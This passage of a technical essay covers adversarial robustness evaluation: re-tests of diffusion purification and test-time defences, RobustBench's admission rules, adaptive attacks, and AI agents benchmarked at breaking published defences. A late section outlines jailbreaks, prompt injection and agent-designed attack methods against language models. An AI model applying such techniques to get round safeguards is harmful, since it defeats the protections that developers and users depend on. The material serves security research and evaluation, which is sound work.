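The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured the error on one CIFAR-10 image by computing the averaged gradient 20 times for each value of $K$. The spread of the results shrank until about $K = 64$ and improved little after that. Earlier tests of the same defence had typically used 10 to 20 passes.

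If every pass also runs a network $T$ times in sequence, an attack with $I$ iterations runs that network

$$I \times K \times T$$

times for each image. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked a defence with $T = 100$ using 200 iterations and 20 passes per iteration, which comes to $200 \times 20 \times 100 = 400{,}000$ forward passes per image. Each of these also needs a backward pass, for a total of 800,000 queries, about 80 times AutoAttack's maximum for an ordinary network. Without early stopping, 512 images would take about 410 million queries. AutoAttack needs about 59 million for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when a network has 60% robust accuracy.

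Running time can grow more slowly than the computation the formula counts, because a graphics card processes several random copies at once. On an NVIDIA A100, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per attack step whether they averaged one copy or ten, and 53 seconds for 128 copies. The $T$ steps cannot run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the previous step.

### The original case for diffusion purification

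A *diffusion model* is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, in 100 steps on CIFAR-10. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes while leaving the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as noise increases. But too much noise also erases the information the classifier needs.

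DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, about five points more than the best comparable network trained without extra data. It also did not require retraining the classifier and was not specific to one type of attack.

The test was weaker than it looked. Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the *adjoint method*, which solves a second equation and uses constant memory, whereas ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with $T$. The adjoint method is accurate only if the numerical solver makes small errors. They averaged 20 random passes and, because of the computation required, attacked only 512 images.

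When they made the denoising steps deterministic, robust accuracy fell by about 31 points, to 39.86%. Randomness could have made the defence more robust, as they suggested, or it could have made the attack weaker. Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a much stronger attack, and the gap shrank to about five points (45.83% with random steps, 41.21% with deterministic ones). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also tested attackers who knew the random draws, and concluded that such defences mostly rely on randomness to evade effective attacks and do little to remove the adversarial change.

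### Better gradients

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a *surrogate process*. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on this shorter process and tests the resulting image on the full defence.

They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD, averaging 20 passes at each of 200 iterations. PGD with the old adjoint gradients left 74.38% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack with the surrogate gradients left 63.60%. PGD with the surrogate gradients left 46.84%, so most of the drop appeared only when both changes were made.

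Another option is *gradient checkpointing*, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This gives the exact gradient but requires an extra forward pass. Li and colleagues used it in their 400,000-pass attack. Doubling the number of iterations or random passes changed the result by less than half a point, so more of the same computation would probably not have helped.

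| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | Iterations × random passes | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack × 20 | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | 200 × 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | exact | 200 × 20 | 512 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 10 × 128 | 256 | 48.05% |

The defended classifier was not the same in every test, and samples this small have a margin of error of four to six points. Even so, the last three results agree closely, and a drop of more than 20 points is too large to be explained by sampling error. The test by Kassis and colleagues used about a third of the passes that Li and colleagues needed. It also used AutoAttack, which suggests that noisy or inaccurate gradients had caused much of AutoAttack's earlier weakness on DiffPure.

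Exact gradients are easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues found that a popular software library rounded the time of each denoising step slightly differently from the checkpointing code that researchers would typically write around it. The discrepancies built up over the 100 steps until the error was as large as the gradient.

Approximations that need less compute can fail. One method treats the purifier in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against this method in Nie and colleagues' tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the assumption is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which keep close to the original image, but that diffusion models substantially change even clean images. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that imitated a purifier with a simpler network and used that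 network's gradients. It worked no better than random noise. A second attack succeeded but occupied two A100 cards for two days, processing 16 images per card per day. At that rate, one card would need 32 days to test 512 images.

### Counting repeated tries

If a randomised defence has a chance $p$ of misclassifying an image on each try, the chance of at least one error in $N$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p = 5\%$, this chance is 40% after ten tries and 64% after twenty. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *DiffHammer* that judging an attack by one purification understates the risk from someone who can submit the same image again.

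Kassis and colleagues compared several ways of counting a failure, each on 256 images.

| What counts as a failure | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| One purification of the final image is wrong | 48.05% |
| Any of 20 purifications of the final image is wrong | 30.86% |
| Most of 10 purifications are wrong | 39.45% |
| Any of 10 purifications is wrong, at any of 100 attack steps | 17.19% |

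The first two rows use a smaller classifier than the last two. The lowest figure allows up to 1,000 purifications per image, and even an unaltered image with a 1% chance of error per purification would almost certainly be misclassified at least once in that many tries. Kassis and colleagues report accuracy on unaltered images after a single purification (89.06%), so their figures do not separate errors caused by the attack from errors caused by repetition.

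The majority vote allows a fairer comparison with an ordinary network because it makes the defence's answer much more stable. Accuracy with the vote was 91.02% on unaltered images. Under attack, with votes over 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy was 47.72%, far below the original claim. It was also below the 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack of the best adversarially trained network in Li and colleagues' tests.

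Purification did better than adversarial training against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The same adversarially trained network kept 8.48% accuracy under $\ell_1$ and 28.98% under $\ell_2$, while DiffPure kept 44.3% and 60.8%. The re-evaluations refute the claim that DiffPure is the most robust defence under $\ell_\infty$, but it still has some robustness to norm-bounded changes.

Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that blends neighbouring pixels, producing smooth changes that noise is less likely to drown out. On CIFAR-10, it left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy under a majority vote of 128 copies. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of a norm, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

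A more recent paper on diffusion defences, *TARO* (2026), reports that this smooth attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while its own purifier remained substantially more robust. The test averaged 20 random passes, and Kassis and colleagues' measurements suggest that gradients are still noisy at that number, so the new purifier's robustness may also drop under an attack that uses more compute.

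Researchers disagree about whether averaging gradients weakens an attack. Wang and colleagues argue that only some random purifications are vulnerable, so the average gradient can point in an unhelpful direction. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones and needs only 10 to 30 iterations. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure by three images out of 256, but it did worse on GDMP, a purifier that uses the original image as a guide, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the standard attack. On this evidence, computing the gradients correctly matters more than how the attacker combines them.

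Some scores are inflated for reasons other than the expense of the attack. MimicDiffusion, another purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. The gradient through that guide requires second derivatives, which are off by default in standard software, so the original attack had almost no useful gradient. Restoring the missing part of the gradient lowered accuracy to 25.78% under a majority vote.

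### Defences that optimise at test time

Other defences adjust the image or the network each time they classify something. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 images. The table shows six of them, with the accuracy of the underlying network for comparison.

| Defence | Time to classify | Reported | Retested | Network alone |
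|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (a layer that solves a differential equation) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Anti-adversary (raises the network's confidence) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier (removes what a detector finds suspicious) | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| ADP (repeated denoising) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
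| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made the underlying network less robust, and one made no difference. Three added between four and six points to networks that had almost no robustness. Only ADP produced a large gain, and its 33.7% is about half of what good adversarial training achieves in a single pass.

Self-supervised purification, the slowest defence, makes 221 forward and backward passes to classify one image. Its reported accuracy came from one of the weakest original tests, a single-step attack computed on the unprotected network. Croce and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack against the full defence, and that attack takes at least 221,000 passes per image.

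The anti-adversary defence shows how misleading the original scores could be. It changes each image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts, so apart from rounding errors it cannot correct a wrong prediction. But it flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that depend on the network's confidence. An attack that uses only the predicted class reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

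An evaluation can use a standard attack and still overestimate robustness. SODEF was originally evaluated by running AutoAttack on the underlying network and testing the resulting images on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the underlying network was robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. Accuracy in this test was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues used the altered version of every image, including those that had not fooled the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

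Two groups also tested ADP independently. Croce and colleagues used 10 iterations, averaging 200 passes in each, and measured 33.7% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim used 200 iterations of 20 passes each and measured 33.48%. The results were close even though the groups divided the computation quite differently. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack had been 59.53%.

Limited compute can restrict even a careful re-evaluation. To fit contrastive purification onto one graphics card, Croce and colleagues cut its batch size from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence. Li and colleagues left one diffusion-based classifier out of their comparison because it took thousands of times as much computation per image as DiffPure, which made it impractical for them to attack.

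### What RobustBench will not admit

RobustBench, a leaderboard meant to measure robustness as accurately as possible within "a reasonable computational budget", avoids most of these problems by accepting only classifiers that meet three conditions. Croce and colleagues give a reason for each condition in their description of the leaderboard.

- **The network's gradients must generally be non-zero.** Otherwise evaluators need gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or approximations made for that particular defence.
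- **The same input must always give the same output.** Random outputs make gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy itself no longer has a single definition.
- **The network must not run an optimisation loop to classify an image.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

DiffPure breaks the second rule, and most of the nine test-time defences break the third. The leaderboard's creators judged that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every design. They acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if a reliable standard test became available.

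The re-evaluations support their caution. AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by 17 points and ADP's by 26, compared with PGD using the same type of gradient. If a leaderboard had accepted these defences under its standard test, DiffPure would have ranked above most ordinary networks of the time.

Exclusion also has a drawback, because a defence that RobustBench excludes does not have to pass any common test. Its developers choose the attack, the number of random passes and the sample of images. DiffPure's published scores at 8/255 range from 10.16% to 81.45%, depending on the attack and on how failures are counted. A reader who sees only the highest score may conclude that purification beats every defence on the leaderboard, even though RobustBench has never tested it.

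The rules may also steer research towards networks that AutoAttack can test easily, mainly adversarially trained ones. Croce and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create RobustBench, warn in their 2022 study of test-time defences that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". This effect is hard to measure, but the rules have not stopped work on random and test-time defences, which researchers have continued to publish at leading conferences. Still, a group that wants a public ranking has a reason to choose a deterministic network, even if a random one would be more robust.

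Faster purifiers could make a common test more practical. Li and colleagues used five denoising steps in most of their experiments, which cuts their attack from 400,000 forward passes to 20,000. They describe this as comparable to AutoAttack. If backward passes are also counted, the total is about four times AutoAttack's maximum on an ordinary network. A leaderboard's maintainers could probably run that attack on a few hundred images per defence, but they would still have to decide whether one error in repeated tries counts as a failure.

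### Is a costly attack a form of security?

Developers could argue that an attack that needs too much compute for evaluators also needs too much for criminals. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power when the question is whether adversarial examples exist. A security team may instead want to know whether anyone will bother to find them.

Defences that take more compute to attack are not consistently more robust. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in a deterministic version of DiffPure while adding the same amount of noise. It kept 41.21% accuracy with 100 steps and 41.41% with one step, although attacking the one-step version took a hundredth of the passes. On CIFAR-10, GDMP uses 144 steps and DiffPure uses 100, but under a majority vote GDMP kept only 16.8% accuracy, compared with 39.45% for DiffPure.

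*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that a moderately long diffusion process improves robust accuracy, partly because gradients through a short one are easier to compute. But a longer diffusion process also adds more noise. When Li and colleagues increased the noise while keeping the number of denoising steps at five, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. The extra noise therefore seems to improve robustness even when the gradients are no harder to compute.

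The best evidence for deterrence comes from attacks that don't use gradients. On a dataset of house numbers, DiffPure classified 92.15% of images correctly against Square with 5,000 queries, compared with 93.93% on unaltered images. The strongest adversarially trained network fell from 95.56% to 67.23%. An attacker who could only query the system would have found DiffPure much harder to fool than that network, at least within 5,000 queries.

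The argument is weaker against attackers who have the model, because denoising steps slow the defender as well. An attack needs about $2IKT$ forward and backward passes, while the defender needs $T$ forward passes for every image, including the harmless ones. The ratio is $2IK$, so adding denoising steps gives the defender no relative advantage. Random passes raise the ratio, but the ten copies that Kassis and colleagues recommend as a practical default took hardly any longer than one on an A100.

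A slow attack also burdens evaluators more than attackers. At 17 seconds per step, a 100-step attack on one CIFAR-10 image takes about 28 minutes on an A100. The 256 images in Kassis and colleagues' tests would take five days if no attack stopped early, and the full test set would take more than six months. Someone trying to get a single picture past a filter needs only 28 minutes. They can run the attack in advance, as Kassis and colleagues point out, and resubmit the picture repeatedly if the system keeps no record of earlier attempts.

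A defence that is slow to attack is more likely to deter an attacker who has only seconds to respond to an image they could not have seen beforehand. But Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use, and a purifier with fewer steps would also be quicker to attack.

A developer who wants to claim that a defence deters attackers should therefore measure how much computation an attack takes. One way would be to plot the share of images broken against the computation spent by the best known attack, and to report how much computation the defender needs per image. The developer would also have to state whether the attacker has the model and how many attempts the attacker gets. These measurements can go out of date quickly. Kassis and colleagues came within about two points of Li and colleagues' result with a third of the passes, and the same attack will take less time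 on faster hardware.

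## Attacks tailored to one defence

AutoAttack, PMA and the greedily built ensembles all follow a procedure chosen in advance, so a defence can score well only because it obstructs that procedure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. One of their examples takes an undefended network and rounds its logits very finely. The outputs then change in tiny steps and are flat in between, so gradient-based attacks get no usable gradient. An attacker who notices the rounding can remove it and attack the original network.

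An evaluator designs an *adaptive attack* for one defence after studying how that defence works. Extra steps of PGD would achieve nothing against some defences that an evaluator could break after a few minutes with the source code. Expert time may therefore be scarcer than computation in evaluation.

### One defence, step by step

Tramèr and colleagues describe their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. In one case, they tested the k-winners-take-all defence, using an adversarially trained network that kept the largest tenth of the values in each layer. The defence's inventors had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for this network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

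The attackers started with the defence's paper and code. The inventors had designed the defence to make gradients useless, yet they had run gradient-based attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and without restarts. They had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, but such examples often fail to transfer. They had not tried any attack that searches using the defended network's own outputs.

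Tramèr and colleagues then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down throughout, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, they plotted the network's outputs close to an unaltered image. Changing the image by less than 0.1% was enough to move the outputs to a new level, where they stayed roughly constant until the next jump. Each gradient therefore reflected only one tiny plateau and gave no information about the wider slope.

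This suggested averaging the gradient over a larger region. If $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the attack follows, up to a constant factor,

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,\, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,\, y)\Big]$$

with $M = 20{,}000$. The formula resembles expectation over transformation, except that here the attacker adds the noise and the defence has none. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training without the k-winners-take-all layers gives over 40% on the same architecture, so the defence had removed nearly all the robustness that training provides.

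This attack computes two million gradients per image, or four million queries, which is more than 400 times AutoAttack's maximum. In this case, expertise helped identify where a very large amount of computation would be useful, but did not save any.

### How thirteen defences fared

Tramèr and colleagues designed new attacks on 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened every one. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks in their original evaluations. The table shows eight of the 13 on CIFAR-10.

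| Defence | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

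The limit on changes was about 8/255 for most of these results, 0.01 for ensemble diversity, and 0.1 in EMPIR's earlier test.

The other five defences did no better. Two methods for detecting adversarial examples caught none of the new examples on CIFAR-10, and a generative classifier with its own detector failed every time on that dataset. A defence against changes to a few pixels failed after a median of 14.8 altered pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. A detector for altered speech recordings raised the median change needed for a successful attack only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

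Some of these defences took little expertise to break. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used PGD with ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, was needed only for the last few points. A thorough fixed test would probably have exposed most of this weakness.

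For one of the detectors, a better search method also saved computation. The detector accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the prediction and an attack can quickly change it. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, then looked for a mixture $\alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$ with the original image $x$ that met both conditions. Trying 1,000 values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack on every mixture it checks, and the search failed when the right value was below 0.0001. A binary search halves the remaining range at each step, so it gets below 0.0001 in 14 steps.

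Asymmetrical adversarial training was the hardest case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It has a separate detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier makes the prediction and the detector for the predicted class can reject it. The inventors' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the wrong-class detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class, made the classifier predict it and then raised that detector's score. They repeated this for each wrong class, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the iterations and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, which suggests that 11% is close to the true figure.

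Ordinary adversarial training is the main defence that has held up in such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack's scores have also proved most reliable on this kind of defence.

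### Warnings and outside evaluations

Croce and Hein had also run AutoAttack on four of the 13 defences. It succeeded only partially on two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Five of the 13 can reject an input instead of classifying it, and AutoAttack cannot test such defences directly.

AutoAttack's software warns evaluators in some cases where its score may be too high. Besides the warning that Square triggers, it checks for random outputs, zero gradients and optimisation during classification. RobustBench's admission rules exclude these three features.

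RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations from outside researchers, and its maintainers particularly welcome them for models that trigger a warning. They hope this will discourage developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result, so a successful outside attack can lower a model's published score. The maintainers can confirm the result by running one forward pass on each altered image, without needing to understand the attack.

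An absence of warnings is weaker evidence, because the checks detect only known symptoms. A defence could make all four of AutoAttack's attacks miss adversarial examples without showing any of those symptoms.

### Searching for the right attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues argued that experts must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could evaluate every defence comprehensively. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* automated part of the work. Its premise is that adaptive attacks mostly combine reusable parts, so a program can search the combinations for one that suits a given defence. This search uses computation in place of expert time and starts again for each defence, whereas greedy ensemble design uses the same attacks on every new network.

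The researchers tested the search on 24 defences. On ten, it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger. The search can use only the parts its designers provide, so it could not have produced a new idea such as the mixture of two images unless someone had already included it.

### AI agents as evaluators

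A language model that can read and write code is less restricted. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and act on the results, can break published defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the permitted limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

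Building the benchmark showed how much expert time goes into work other than designing attacks. The researchers found 211 suitable papers with published code, but could get the code to run for only 46, and gave up on most of the others after a few hours each. Those 46 papers supplied 51 "real-world" defences. Another 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse.

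The agents had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then extend that step into a full attack. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version of the paper, the number of successes fell at each of these four stages.

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
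| Single-step attack | 13 |
| Full attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. When an agent reached the last stage and masked gradients misled its attack, it never found the right fix. More steps of PGD would not have solved these programming and diagnosis problems.

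The attempts cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Attempting all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes each. That is similar to the 41 minutes AutoAttack took on 1,000 images in Melis and colleagues' test of a WideResNet, though the hardware was different.

The scores rose within months. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. All their agents together broke 37% and 87%. The combined score counts a defence as broken if any agent succeeds, as in an attack ensemble. Here too, the combination broke more defences than its best member but required more computation.

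These results are for 2025 models, and there appear to be no published scores on this benchmark for 2026 models. Evidence from a related task suggests that newer models would score far higher. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both that paper and AutoAdvExBench. Breaking a classifier's defence requires different knowledge, but it also depends on understanding and running unfamiliar code, which many of the earlier agents failed to do.

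Even a perfect evaluator would not score 100%, because a defence with 80% accuracy on unaltered images and a true robust accuracy of 45% could never count as broken. If the true robust accuracy were zero, lowering accuracy from 80% to 39% would count as a break but leave a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. An evaluator who uses agents should therefore report the accuracy they reached as well as whether they passed the threshold.

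The amount spent also matters, because an agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for it. AutoAdvExBench sets no limit on computation but asks researchers to report how much they used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which studies agents on software-security tasks, proposes a stricter method that counts a task as solved at a given budget only if the agent stayed within it. Applied to classifier defences, this method would show how many an evaluator could expect to break for \$1, \$10 or \$100 each.

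### Language models

Fixed tests are even less reliable for language models. Their defences have to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to make a model produce something it should refuse, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Each attempt can require the model to generate a long response, and a person or another model may then have to judge whether the attack worked. A published set of attacks quickly becomes outdated, because developers can train their models to refuse exactly those examples.

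*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one study in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences and another in which they bypassed all eight, and notes that such attacks have exposed weaknesses in defences that looked robust to fixed attacks. Its own adaptive attacker gets at most ten rounds of feedback and cannot apply what it learns to another page or defence. Ten rounds is a much shorter search than the thousands of queries an image may face, so surviving it is weaker evidence that a stronger attacker would fail.

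Agents can automate this work too. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 earlier attack methods and an evaluation with a fixed compute budget designed new methods that outperformed the earlier ones. Each attack in AutoAdvExBench targets one particular defence, whereas the methods in *Claudini* are meant to work on other models and tasks as well. Once published, such methods can be added to the next fixed test, and developers can then adapt to them too.

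### A first filter and a tighter bound

A fixed test gives scores that evaluators can compare, because every defence faces the same attacks with the same settings. Evaluators can also use it to reject many weak defences without expert time. Under AutoAttack, a k-winners-take-all network scored far below the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. That was enough to show which defence was better, even though a tailored attack can reduce the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network almost to zero.

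A tailored attack gives a tighter upper bound on one defence's robust accuracy, but the result depends on the evaluator's skill and persistence, so comparing such scores can be unfair. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and nobody studies an equally robust one, the first will probably have the lower score. Leaderboards that publish the best known accuracy have this problem whenever some models get more attention than others.

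Expert time is most valuable when it could change a decision. Defences that score near the top of the fixed test therefore need further study, especially if, like diffusion purification, they work differently from ordinary adversarial training. A defence that scores well below its rivals rarely needs it, unless someone wants to know whether the underlying idea has merit.
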